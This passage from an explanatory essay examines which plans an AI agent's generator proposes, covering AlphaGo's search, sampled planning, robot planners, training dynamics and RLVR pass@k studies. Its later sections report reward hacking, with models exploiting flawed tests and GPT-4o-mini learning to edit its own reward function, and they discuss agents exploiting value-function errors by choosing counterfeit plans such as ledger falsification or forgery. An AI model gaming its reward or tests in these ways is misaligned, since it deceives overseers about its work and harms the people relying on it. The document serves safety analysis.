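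One of the changes affects reach because the changed program draws moves at random according to the exact solution, whereas the original always takes the move with the highest total. Suppose again that an untried move with a prior of 0.0001 has a default equal to the scores of the others. It has about a 15% chance of being visited in 1,600 random draws. Under the original rule it would have no chance in that many visits, because it would be tried only after the favourite had received 5,000.

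The effect of a prior of exactly zero depends on the planner's design. A planner that draws steps from the priors never draws one with a zero prior, however valuable it would be. A common alternative to the formula above makes each step's share proportional to P(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), so a step with a zero prior gets no share. Under AlphaZero's rule, a zero-prior move never gets a bonus, but the search will still try it if its default value alone beats the other moves' totals. The proofs by Grill and colleagues assume that every prior is above zero, so they don't cover this case. Removing a step from the list of options is a more reliable way to put it permanently out of reach than setting its prior to zero.

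### Two moves in Go

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which used essentially the same search as AlphaZero, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo won the second game after playing move 37, which surprised the commentators. Lee's only win came in the fourth game, where he played a move 78 that AlphaGo had not predicted. People often say that AlphaGo's policy network gave both moves a prior of about 1 in 10,000, so the search seems to have found one move and missed another with the same prior.

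The first-hand accounts support only part of this. Google reported after the match that move 37 "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". It gave the same figure for move 78 but didn't specify who might have played it. Google DeepMind's current page on AlphaGo repeats both figures without mentioning humans. The chance that a human would play a move isn't necessarily the prior that the search used. The two may well have been close, since DeepMind trained AlphaGo partly on human experts' games, but the accounts don't confirm this.

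If both priors were 1 in 10,000, the selection rule may explain the difference. Move 37 was AlphaGo's own, so it was at the root of the tree, where every simulation starts. Move 78 was Lee's reply, which the search had to find further down. As an invented example, suppose the program runs 100,000 simulations and 3,000 of them reach the position where Lee could reply. If the default score equals the favourite's, the search tries a move with this prior only after the favourite has about 5,000 visits. The favourite can easily get that many at the root, but not at a position with only 3,000 visits in all.

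This would explain why AlphaGo failed to foresee the move, but not why it lost. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond, a 9-dan professional, reviewed the game and concluded that move 78 did not work. It nevertheless led AlphaGo into a fatal mistake, which senior members of the DeepMind team were still trying to understand the next day. Once Lee had played move 78, its prior no longer mattered, because the search started from the new position. AlphaGo's mistake must have come from something else, such as a low prior for the correct reply or a wrong score for the positions that followed.

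David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, did not settle which. According to the news site beSUCCESS, he said after the game that a program that improves by playing itself can have "holes in its knowledge" and that it is hard to say where. In June 2016 Aja Huang, also on the team, said that they had fixed the weakness and that AlphaGo would now keep its advantage after move 78. The match is therefore good evidence that a search can find and choose a move that people would hardly ever play, but weaker evidence that a search lost a game because a low prior kept it from finding a move.

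### Searching a sample of the steps

AlphaZero's rule compares every available move, which works in Go because there are at most 362, counting the pass. But a robot's joint can take any angle within its range, and nobody can list all the sentences an agent might write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that the standard version of MuZero assumes the search can list every action.

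Hubert and colleagues removed this assumption in a program called Sampled MuZero. Whenever the search adds a position to the tree, the program draws K actions from the generator and ignores all other actions at that position. It then applies the usual selection rule to the sample. Likely actions are already more likely to be drawn, so using their priors unchanged would count those priors twice. The program corrects for this by dividing each prior by the probability of drawing that action. If it draws directly from the generator, the corrected prior is the action's share of the K draws.

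The reach formula now applies at every position in the tree, with K in place of N. A move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has about a 0.5% chance of being among 50 draws. If it isn't drawn, further simulations at that position will never try it. More time lets the agent look further ahead along the moves it drew, whereas the ordinary search would eventually try every move with a positive prior. Hubert and colleagues mention that a program could draw extra actions at positions with many visits, which would give some of the missed moves another chance to be considered.

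Designers can also flatten the probabilities before drawing moves. Suppose three moves have priors of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. If the program draws in proportion to the square roots of these numbers, the third move's chance on each draw rises from 0.01% to about 0.8%. The correction then gives the move a low prior within the search, so the search may still not try it even when it is available.

To measure how much sampling weakens performance, the team trained versions of the program to play Go with 15, 25, 50 and 100 draws and compared them with a MuZero that could use all 362 moves. Play improved with the number of draws, and 50 were enough to nearly match the full program. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has 18 actions, 2 draws were too few for efficient learning, but with 3, performance quickly approached that of the full search. The method also learned to control a simulated human body with 56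 separate controls, where listing every action would be infeasible.

These results don't establish that rare moves hardly matter. In a footnote, Hubert and colleagues say that an ordinary MuZero with a limited number of simulations also visits only the high-prior moves, so both programs in the comparison neglect rare moves. Each Go result also comes from a single training run and measures average playing strength. A move that decides one game in a thousand would barely change that average, but a plan that an agent adopts once in a thousand decisions could matter a great deal to its owners.

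### When a correct world model is not enough

In Go, the generator starts from a short list of legal moves. A robot has so many possible movements that a planner without a good generator may find nothing useful, even if it judges plans well. Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*. They gave planners the true reward function and a perfect world model, which was the physics simulator the robots moved in. The planners did not use a learned value function. Any failure therefore had to come from the search, including which plans it proposed and how far it looked ahead.

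The team used two simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" with 8 joints and a small humanoid robot, the OP3, with 20. Each had to walk forwards, walk backwards, and move into a series of target poses. The planners drew 2,000 sequences of 30 actions and used the predicted rewards to select among them. At first these sequences were random numbers centred on zero, generated without any information about how a body moves.

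On the humanoid, the planners scored between 10 and 13 points on all three tasks, while a successful trained agent scored about 480, 570 and 730. The planners did better on the ant. They scored 715 to 780 points for walking, compared with about 1,580 for the trained agent, and up to 400 for the poses, compared with 650.

A simplified calculation shows why the number of joints matters so much. Suppose that a body stays upright for one moment only if each joint moves in the correct one of two directions. The ant has 8 joints, so a random proposal is correct with probability 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256, and 2,000 draws will almost certainly include a correct one. For the humanoid, with 20 joints, the probability is 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million, and 2,000 draws have only a 0.2% chance of including a correct one. These figures cover a single moment, and a plan has 30. Real bodies tolerate more error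 than this, but the humanoid's trials ended whenever it fell, which Byravan and colleagues suggest partly explains its low scores.

They then replaced the random numbers with a generator that had learned, without information about the task, to copy a successful agent's movements. With the same perfect world model, the better of the two planners now scored 187, 472 and 178 on the humanoid's tasks and up to 1,291 on the ant's walking tasks. The generator put useful plans within reach because it had learned ordinary movement. But when the humanoid walked forwards, the generator scored 277 without any planning, more than either planner achieved with the perfect model. The ant's scores for the target poses did not improve.

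The team also tried reusing parts of a trained agent when training on the same task or a different one. Reusing the world model helped little, even on the same task, because the agent still lacked good proposals. Reusing the generator sped up learning on the same task but could do harm on a different one. A generator trained on walking forwards concentrated its proposals too narrowly for the target poses, and one trained on the poses was unlikely to generate backwards walking. Both slowed learning and lowered final performance, especially for the humanoid.

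So even if the money-earning agent understands printing presses, banknotes and police work, it can reach a plan for forgery only if its generator suggests buying a press.

### Proposals the world model can predict

Byravan and colleagues gave their planners a perfect model, but most agents have to learn one. A learned model is reliable mainly for actions like those in its training data. If the generator proposes a plan with other kinds of actions, the agent may consider the plan but judge it by a false prediction.

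*Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in world models like those Destrade and colleagues used, which predict a compressed description of what happens next. A walking robot's training data contain coordinated movements, but a standard planner draws its first candidates from a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, so the commands to different joints are unrelated. The model then has to predict the results of movements unlike those in its training data.

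The method makes the planner's random numbers represent skills, which are codes for short sequences of four actions, instead of individual actions. One neural network learns to compress each sequence into a skill, and another learns to turn a skill back into actions suited to the robot's current state. Training pushes the skills towards the same Gaussian from which the planner draws, so the second network turns the planner's usual random draws into movements that resemble the data. The world model then learns to predict the effects of skills instead of individual actions.

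Couso Coddou and colleagues prove a limit on the error this leaves. In a given state, let q be the distribution of skills in training and π₀ the distribution from which the planner first draws. Then

average error on π₀ ≤ average error on q + B · √(½ KL(q, π₀))

where B is an upper limit on the error of any prediction. If the two distributions are the same, the last term disappears and the model is no worse on the planner's first proposals than on its own training data. A divergence of 0.02 adds at most a tenth of B. At 2 the extra term equals B, and the guarantee is worthless.

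In tests with three world models and four standard tasks, planning with skills raised the average success rate for goals 80 steps away from 42% to 62%. For goals 20 steps away, the rate rose from 87% to 92%. In a harder task, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze. It reached goals two cells away in 38% of trials with skills, compared with 0.4% without them. The data, the planner and its budget were the same in both cases.

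Two further experiments indicate that the advantage comes from the match with the data. Without the part of the training that pushes skills towards the Gaussian, the advantage disappeared, and on three of the four tasks the skills did worse than ordinary actions. Adjusting the planner's Gaussian afterwards to the overall average and spread of the skills did not restore the advantage, probably because proposals can resemble the data as a whole and still be wrong for the robot's present position. For example, a sensible movement for a standing robot is useless to one lying on its back.

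More search usually did not make up for worse proposals. In 13 of 16 combinations of task and distance, a planner that drew skills once and took the best beat one that drew ordinary actions and refined them over several rounds. Refinement could also lower the success rate, as in a two-room navigation task where a single round of skills reached 94% of the goals 80 steps away and repeated refinement of skills reached 69%. The proof covers only the first draws and a single prediction, so it does not apply after refinement changes the proposals.

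Better predictions may not explain all of the improvement. In a block-pushing task, skills raised the success rate even though the world model was no more accurate over long distances. Couso Coddou and colleagues suggest that skills may also help by directing the search towards behaviour found in the data. That would affect which plans the generator can reach, like the effect Byravan and colleagues found with a perfect model. All the tests were in simulation and used skills of a fixed length.

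Keeping proposals close to the data mostly rules out bad short movements, since the planner rarely draws a movement unlike any in the recordings. It is less effective for longer plans, because familiar parts can combine into a plan that is new as a whole. The maze robot used short movements from its data to plan routes to distant goals, and the money-earning agent could put together the ledger plan from ordinary steps in the same way.

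## Tracing what training teaches the generator

The calculations so far took the generator's priors as given. Those priors come from training, in which the scores of earlier plans change what the generator proposes later. Suppose that, early in training, the money-earning agent's generator proposes programming contracts about 90% of the time and the ledger edit about 10% of the time. It has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proposing to forge banknotes and has never done so. The value function gives the ledger edit a low score whenever it appears. How the probabilities of the edit and the forgery then change depends on how the designers train the generator, which is commonly done in one of four ways.

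### Four ways to train a generator

In imitation, the designers collect examples of good behaviour and adjust the generator to make those examples more probable. An example of a programming contract makes contracts more likely and everything else less likely, because the probabilities add up to one. The ledger edit becomes less likely because it is missing from the examples, as forgery is, and its low score plays no part. This effect is weak for a rare plan. If the generator has a separate adjustable number for each plan and otherwise matches the examples, each update lowers an absent plan's number in proportion to that plan's probability. With steps of size one, forgery would need about 10,000 updates to fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

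With policy gradients, the agent samples its own plans. Training then changes the probability of each sampled plan according to its advantage, which is how much better the plan did than expected:

θ ← θ + η · A(p) · ∇log π(p)

Here θ stands for the generator's parameters, π(p) for the prior of plan p, A(p) for its advantage and η for the step size. If the agent expected 40 and the ledger edit scored −20, the advantage is −60 and the update makes the edit less likely. Forgery has no term in the update because the agent never sampled it.

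Many developers of language models replace the expected score with the average score of a group of attempts. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and that of each failure is about −0.4. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is zero, so the rewards do not change how likely the failed plans are.

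A negative advantage also applies to every step of a failed attempt, including the sound ones. *AGPO* (2026) argues that penalising wrong answers can damage useful knowledge they contain, such as a language model's command of language.

When actions are numbers, such as the price the agent quotes for a job, training can pass a gradient through the critic into the actor:

Δθ ∝ (∂Q/∂a) · (∂a/∂θ)

This works like the gradient ascent on plans described earlier, but it changes the actor's parameters instead of a single plan. The first factor is the slope of the critic's estimate Q at the action a, and the second is how the action depends on those parameters. If the estimate rises with the quote at $20, training raises the quote, even if the agent has never asked for $21. An action that never occurred can influence the generator, but only through the critic's estimate of its value, so the actor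 can learn the critic's errors. A low score doesn't change the actor if slightly higher and lower quotes score no better, because the slope is then zero.

AlphaZero trains its generator on the results of search. After each search, training adjusts the priors P(a) to reduce

−Σ y(a) log P(a)

where y(a) is again move a's share of the visits. The sum is smallest when the priors equal the visit shares. Suppose the money-earning agent searches in this way and makes 1,580 visits to the contracts, 20 to the ledger edit and none to forgery. The ledger edit gets a target of 1.25% and forgery a target of zero. The plan that the search never evaluated therefore gets a lower target than the plan that it tried and found bad.

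Byravan and colleagues trained their robots' generators partly by copying the planner's actions. They warn that copying alone can produce poor behaviour if the planner can't improve on the generator's first proposals, so they added an update that directly favours high-value actions. When they used both methods, they could remove the planner after training without losing performance. Generators that learned from the planner's experience without copying its actions did not work reliably without the planner, possibly because it had been discarding bad proposals that they still made.

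### From rejected to never proposed

The high-value update that Byravan and colleagues used shows how fast rejection can change a generator. Like AlphaZero's search, it balances a high average score against departure from the old priors, but it measures the departure in the opposite direction, as KL(π(new), π(old)). If Q is a plan's value and β is the weight on staying close to the old priors, the solution is the exponential rule mentioned earlier:

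π(new) ∝ π(old) · exp(Q/β)

Byravan and colleagues set the equivalent of β so that the generator changes by no more than a fixed amount per update.

For two plans, each round multiplies the odds of the lower-valued plan by exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their values. In this example, β = 1 and the scores are rescaled so that the ledger edit is worth 1 less than the contracts. The edit starts at odds of 1 to 9, and each round multiplies those odds by about 0.37. The last column uses the reach formula for an agent that draws 256 plans.

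| Rounds of training | Prior of the ledger edit | Chance that 256 draws include it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | 1 in 25 | Over 99% |
| 3 | 1 in 180 | 76% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,300 | 17% |
| 10 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.1% |

At the start, the agent considers the ledger edit in practically every search and rejects it. After ten rounds, it almost never considers the edit, because repeated rejection has trained it not to propose it. The value function has given the edit the same low score throughout.

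How fast a plan's prior falls depends on β and on the training method. With β = 10, the ledger edit still has a prior of about 6% after five rounds. Plain policy gradients are also slower, because the agent samples a plan less often as it becomes rarer, and so has fewer chances to penalise it. With one adjustable number per plan and steps of size one, lowering the probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,300 would take roughly 670 average updates.

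By the same arithmetic, good plans become rare when the value function underrates them. Suppose the agent rejects buying the software licence because it underestimates what owning one is worth. After five rounds at the same gap, the generator also proposes the licence plan only once in 1,300 draws on average. If somebody then corrected the value function, five more rounds of the exact formula could restore the plan. But in practice training estimates the update from sampled plans, so the agent would first have to propose the licence again, which takes 1,300 draws on average. The value function may never be corrected if the agent can learn the licence's true value only by buying one.

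### Plans that training never samples

A neural network uses the same parameters for many plans, so training on one plan can change the prior of another that the agent has never sampled.

Suppose the generator rates each plan by adding up weights for its features, and the plan's odds rise exponentially with this total. The ledger edit has two features, opening the ledger and writing a false figure. Penalizing the edit lowers both weights by 1. Padding a client's invoice also involves writing a false figure, so the odds of that plan fall to 37% of what they were. Honest bookkeeping becomes less likely too, because it involves opening the ledger. If training later rewards honest bookkeeping, the weight for opening the ledger goes back up, and the ledger edit regains some of its prior probability.

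How far a lesson spreads therefore depends on what features the network has learned, and this differs between models. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, training models on some of the exploits and testing them on others. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task. After this training, OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS, also used the other exploits more often, so training on one set of plans made unpractised plans more likely. Alibaba's Qwen models used the other exploits more often only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack.

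A model can also find a new plan during a task, and training can then make the model more likely to use it again. In *expert iteration*, a form of imitation, designers sample attempts, keep those with high reward and train the model to copy them. *Honesty to Subterfuge* added a stage in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reflected on its earlier attempts at a task and tried again. With this stage, the model learned more strategies for gaming the task, including editing its own reward function. By reflecting, a model can find strategies that it would hardly ever produce on a first attempt, and training it to copy the successful attempts then raises the prior of those strategies.

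### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

If training can reinforce only what the generator already samples, what it can generate before training might limit what it can generate afterwards. Researchers have tested this with language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The training starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text. A program then checks each of the model's answers to mathematics or coding problems and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

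The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It is the reach formula applied to correct answers and averaged over problems. To reduce the effect of luck, researchers make n attempts at each problem, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 correct answers in 256 attempts, for example, pass@16 is about 12%. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) explains why the measure matters for training: a model can reinforce a correct line of reasoning only if it samples one.

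Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RLVR raised pass@1 but often lowered pass@k for large k. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives percentages.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
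|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

A model can improve on average and still lose the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

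The trained models also solved few problems that the base models could not. On a 30-problem mathematics examination, a base model solved 23 problems within its budget of attempts, and the trained model solved 19 of the same 23. On a range of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of these. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' coverage. Yue and colleagues read a base model's reasoning for 25 school-level problems that it had solved in under 5% of attempts, and they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

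Yue and colleagues suggest that the base model's priors both enable and limit the training. So many texts are possible that a model would almost never earn a reward without good priors. But most texts that depart from those priors are nonsense and earn nothing, so training keeps returning to texts the priors already favor. By contrast, a small model trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model at every k they measured. The teacher supplied solutions that the student was unlikely to sample.

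Other researchers dispute this conclusion. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues argue that longer reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a mechanism. As with any plan built step by step, the chance of producing a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. If each of 20 steps has a 50% chance of being right, the whole solution has about a 1 in a million chance. If training on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 90%, the chance for the whole solution rises to 12%. The model has only improved at steps it could already take, but a solution that was very unlikely to appear in 256 attempts is now almost certain to.

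Pass@256 can also fall while the model learns to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the model could not solve at first became solvable, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. When updates used only problems on which all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. GRPO's group rule, described above, would provide no learning signal from eight failures, so the improvement probably depended on a rule that still penalises them, or on later attempts at the same problems.

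Cai and colleagues combined the approaches. They had the model attempt each training problem 256 times, picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what it could solve, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to these before running GRPO. They did this three times for each of five models. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, but fell by 0.5 points under ordinary RLVR. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed. The totals imply that they also failed 38 that the base models had solved.

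The improvement doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can do this, since the teacher's solutions came from outside. The results for ordinary RLVR are more relevant to that question, and they varied greatly around their average. RLVR raised pass@256 for the Qwen3 model from 12.2% to 36.7% on one 30-problem exam, but lowered it for the Llama model from 73.6% to 55.4% on a set of 500 problems.

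The newest theoretical papers mostly support a limit on what training can teach the generator. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without outside exploration, ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model already contains. It attributes the collapse to small samples, which can make the model settle on a wrong answer when right and wrong answers compete. It recommends preserving variety in the model's answers to those problems and sharpening the model on easy ones.

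*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, from October 2026, examines how changes in each problem's success rate determine the pass@k curve and limit how often the curves of the base and trained models can cross. According to its subtitle, every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k. For that to happen, training must raise the success rate on some problems and lower it on others, since a model that improved on every problem would improve at every k.

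Part of the disagreement is about the word "contain". A language model gives almost every text some positive probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Reinforcement learning can hardly add anything if a base model contains everything it could ever produce, but the 20-step calculation shows how training could add a great deal if the model contains only what it produces in a few hundred attempts. A limited number of attempts is the relevant standard for judging what a planner will consider. By that standard, the evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model concentrate on solutions it could already find, sometimes lets it find new ones, and often makes it lose others. The experiments by Yue and Cai used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish what much longer training would do to much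 larger ones.

### Rewarding honest answers and getting more cheating

The repeated-rejection calculation scores each plan separately. But a language model that reasons in writing can consider a bad plan and reject it within a single text, and training may then reinforce the whole text. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) showed that this can increase cheating even if every reinforced text ends in an honest answer.

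GPT-4o-mini received coding problems, each with a set of test cases, one of which was wrong. For instance, a program meant to find the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 might have to return 20 to pass. The only way to pass every test was to write a special case for the wrong one, which counted as a hack. When a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the problem) encouraged the model to do this if necessary, 28% of its answers were hacks.

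The team then built a training set without hacks. They sampled ten answers per problem, used another language model to identify the hacks, and kept one honest answer for each problem that had one. They checked the data by hand and removed two or three hacks the other model had missed. This left 146 examples, each with its written reasoning. They then trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate these examples without the prompt that encouraged hacking, a step they call re-contextualization.

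On new problems of the same kind, the re-contextualized model hacked significantly more often than before training. A model trained on honest answers with the original prompt kept hacked less often. The team also reports that re-contextualized training on honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. As one reader objected, that comparison is uneven because the ordinary training kept the prompt, so the model may have learned to hack when told to.

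The team attributes this to the reasoning in the training examples. The model mentions the tests in half of the examples, says it intends to pass them in 32%, and identifies a test as wrong in 20%. In one example, it notices the error about the smallest number, says that it could build a workaround, and then writes the correct program. Training on that example reinforces the thought of the workaround along with the honest answer. Because the training examples no longer include the prompt that encouraged this reasoning, the model learns to produce it without being asked.

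The increase is less puzzling if we separate how often the model considers a hack from how often it goes through with one. Suppose it considers hacking on 10% of problems and goes through with it in 20% of those cases, so it hacks 2% of the time. Suppose that after training on honest answers, it considers hacking on 40% of problems and goes through with it in 10% of those cases. It now rejects a larger share of the hacks it considers, but it hacks 4% of the time because it considers hacking more often.

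This also fits the team's results from training other OpenAI models on the same data. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. A model that already considers hacking on most problems can't consider it much more often, so the honest answers can reduce its hacking overall. In every model, however, re-contextualized training led to more hacking than ordinary training on the honest answers. The team takes this as evidence against a purely "subliminal" effect, in which a model passes on a trait through apparently unrelated data, because they would expect such an effect to fail between different base models.

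In the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) interprets the result as support for his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. Another reader objected that an update favours whatever change most easily makes the model produce the same text, and that this change may not strengthen the computation that originally produced it. The experiment shows that the model learned from the written reasoning, but not which internal computation training strengthened.

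The team found the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say that re-contextualization is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They worry more broadly that any training that makes a model reason more about hacking might also make it hack more, however accurately the designers label the results. Several readers proposed training on the same honest programs with the reasoning removed, which the team agreed would be informative. The written reasoning would be the likely cause if the increase in hacking disappeared, whereas an increase that remained would have to come from something in the programs themselves.

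## Judging the arguments about counterfeit plans

Rewarding a generator for honest work makes it propose more honest work. Whether it also keeps the generator away from counterfeits that it never tried in training is debated at length in *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, a question thread on the online forum LessWrong. A safety property is adversarially robust if it holds even when something is searching for inputs that break it.

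A pessimist and an optimist wrote most of the exchange. The pessimist expects an agent's own planning to find the errors in its value function, while the optimist expects a reasonably trained agent to leave most of those errors alone. The optimist thinks the value function need not withstand an attack, but doesn't think a good one is easy to learn.

Their main example is a fake diamond that the pessimist calls a "Liemond". The designers want diamonds, but the value function scores Liemonds just as high, and Liemonds are much cheaper to make. Suppose a diamond costs $100, a Liemond costs $1, and each adds a point to the agent's score. With $1,000, the agent can get 10 points from diamonds or 1,000 from Liemonds.

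The pessimist imagines this agent deciding what to think about next. It could simulate other superintelligences, some of them perhaps hostile, or it could research diamonds or Liemonds. If the agent knows that a hostile mind might manipulate it, it will avoid the simulations. It has no similar reason to avoid Liemonds, which by its own scores are an easy way to achieve its goal. This example shows what the agent would choose if Liemonds were already an option, but it doesn't explain how the option came up, which is what most of the exchange is about.

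### Search without an enemy

The person who asked the question couldn't see where an adversary would come from. ChatGPT needs robust safeguards because some of its users try to break them. But if an agent tries to break its own safeguards, its designers have already made a serious mistake somewhere else.

The pessimist replied that the adversary is the agent's planning. A tree-search agent takes the action with the best predicted score. If the value function scores some outcome far too high, the search selects for that outcome, because it compares actions only by their scores.

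This doesn't require hostility. A participant in *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* gives the example of a tabletop game whose referee has written the rules and planned some epic battles. The players discover that the rules let them combine bread, garlic and a basic healing potion to make an enormous explosion, and they use it to kill the final boss. They have nothing against the referee and are only playing well.

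Another participant suggests that designers may often need only a milder kind of robustness, in which selecting strongly for a high score also selects about as strongly for what the designers want. The participant adds that the milder kind may amount to the stricter kind when a high score and what the designers want compete for a limited resource. In the diamond example, money spent on Liemonds can't be spent on diamonds, so an agent that maximises its score makes no diamonds, even though nothing in it opposes them.

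The optimist objects to treating the planning module as a separate agent. People use planning methods that have worked before and avoid methods likely to fool them, such as paying someone to write the most convincing-looking plan possible. They don't judge every conceivable plan and accept whichever scores highest. Another participant asks whether you should believe a 30,000-word book that a genie wrote to convince you, as strongly as possible, that it contains the solution to AI alignment.

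A sensible reader would distrust the genie's book, but in both examples the reader can recognise the source as dangerous. An agent gets no such warning about Liemonds if its value function does not distinguish them from diamonds. It might still notice that a plan's expected return is a hundred times the usual. The optimist points out that people do reject plans for being too unusual or too extreme, and an agent could learn the same caution. That would help with the $1 Liemond but not with a fake that cost $90, and it would also lead the agent to reject some real discoveries.

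The two sides agree about some designs. The optimist accepts that a tree-search agent that takes the highest-scoring action is optimising for its value function, but adds that something must first propose the actions. Both sides accept that the exp(U/T) sampler, which weights every history by its score, needs a robust value function. They disagree about agents whose learned generator decides which plans the value function scores.

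The pessimist exempted language models, arguing that they needed robust safeguards only against their users because they had no planning module. That exemption looks outdated because language models now reason in writing and can compare cheating with answering honestly before they act.

### What honest training leaves out

The optimist's main argument is based on how the generator learned. The agent received reward for real diamonds, so training strengthened whatever led to them, such as recognising a diamond or asking a jeweller. Making Liemonds takes different steps, which no reward strengthened. The value function might give a Liemond a high score if the agent came across one, but the agent has learned nothing that would make it aim for Liemonds rather than diamonds. It also wouldn't make Liemonds by accident, because a failed attempt to make diamonds would produce some other kind of junk.

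The same applies when the agent enters a new environment and has to learn how to get diamonds there. It might read books, search the web or ask people, and what it learns will mostly be about diamonds. To learn how to make Liemonds, it would have to ask different questions. As it finds more diamonds, training further strengthens the methods that found them, so plans for getting real diamonds become more common among those it considers.

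The argument is about what the agent tends to do, so the agent could still generate a Liemond plan, and might choose one that came up. The argument also relies on an assumption about what the agent will come across. Anyone who looks up how to make diamonds soon reads about cubic zirconia and moissanite, cheaper stones that look much like diamonds, and the same sources usually explain that these are not diamonds. An agent would pass them over if its goal is tied to what people call diamonds, but might not if its goal is tied to clear, hard, brilliant stones.

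The pessimist compares Liemonds to 1,000 needles in a haystack. Even if the designers restrict the agent's reasoning until only five needles are within reach, the pessimist argues, the agent is still an optimiser, and optimisers are good at searching haystacks. The optimist rejects the comparison because the agent is looking for diamonds, and its own habits determine how many Liemonds are in the haystack.

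Under the reach formula, going from 1,000 needles to five makes a Liemond 200 times rarer, but a search with 200 times as many draws cancels the improvement. Suppose that one proposal in 100,000 is a Liemond plan and that it outscores every honest plan.

| Plans drawn per decision | Chance that the agent chooses a Liemond plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% |

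When the agent draws a million plans and keeps only the best one, it doesn't help that nearly all of them are honest. A high proportion of honest plans does protect an agent that draws few plans or acts on the first good one. The optimist seems to have such an agent in mind when arguing that it would pick a plan for real money before it had thought of a counterfeit one. The pessimist replies that smart agents generate several plans and compare them. The optimist is right about weak search, and the pessimist is right about strong search.

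The virtuous circle can also run in reverse, as the optimist acknowledges in passing. If the agent expects 10 points and its value function assigns 1,000 to a batch of Liemonds, the surprise is much larger than any diamond could produce. An agent that learns from its own estimates would strongly reinforce whatever led to the Liemonds. If people inspect the batch and mark it as worthless, training would discourage those plans instead. Whether training makes Liemond plans rarer therefore depends on whether anyone checks the results.

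The pessimist worries mainly about what happens after training. Suppose that only one type of Liemond was possible in the training environment and that the designers corrected the agent whenever it made one. In a new environment, a second type becomes possible. The value function has never learned to rate it low, and the generator has never learned to avoid it. The optimist at first considered this an ordinary change of environment, which can cause trouble for any learned system. The pessimist answered that the change only exposes the errors, and the agent itself then searches for ways to exploit them. The optimist would accept that the agent could search in that direction, but not that it will, because it could search in many other directions.

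A planner may be able to consider a new type of plan without tending to do so. The claim that it will consider such plans needs a further premise, either that the generator often proposes them or that the search is large enough to find them anyway. The optimist's answer that there are many other directions also needs a premise, because their number matters only if the agent searches few of them.

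### How close a forgery is to honest work

The two then switched to money. According to the optimist, the agent would choose counterfeiting only if its world model represented counterfeit money well enough to plan for it, its value function did not, and its generator tended to propose counterfeiting over honest work.

The pessimist disputes both conditions. An agent doesn't need to have encountered an idea before to plan with it. Nikola Tesla had no three-phase motor in his model of the world before he invented one, but he knew enough about electricity to work out how it would behave. A value function also doesn't have to understand anything. It takes in a predicted state and returns a number, which may be large for a room full of forged notes.

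The optimist finds this combination odd. If the world model represents the notes as forged, that information should be part of the state that the value function scores, so the value function should learn to use it. This doesn't follow. Suppose the value function is

V = (number of notes) + w × (number of forged notes)

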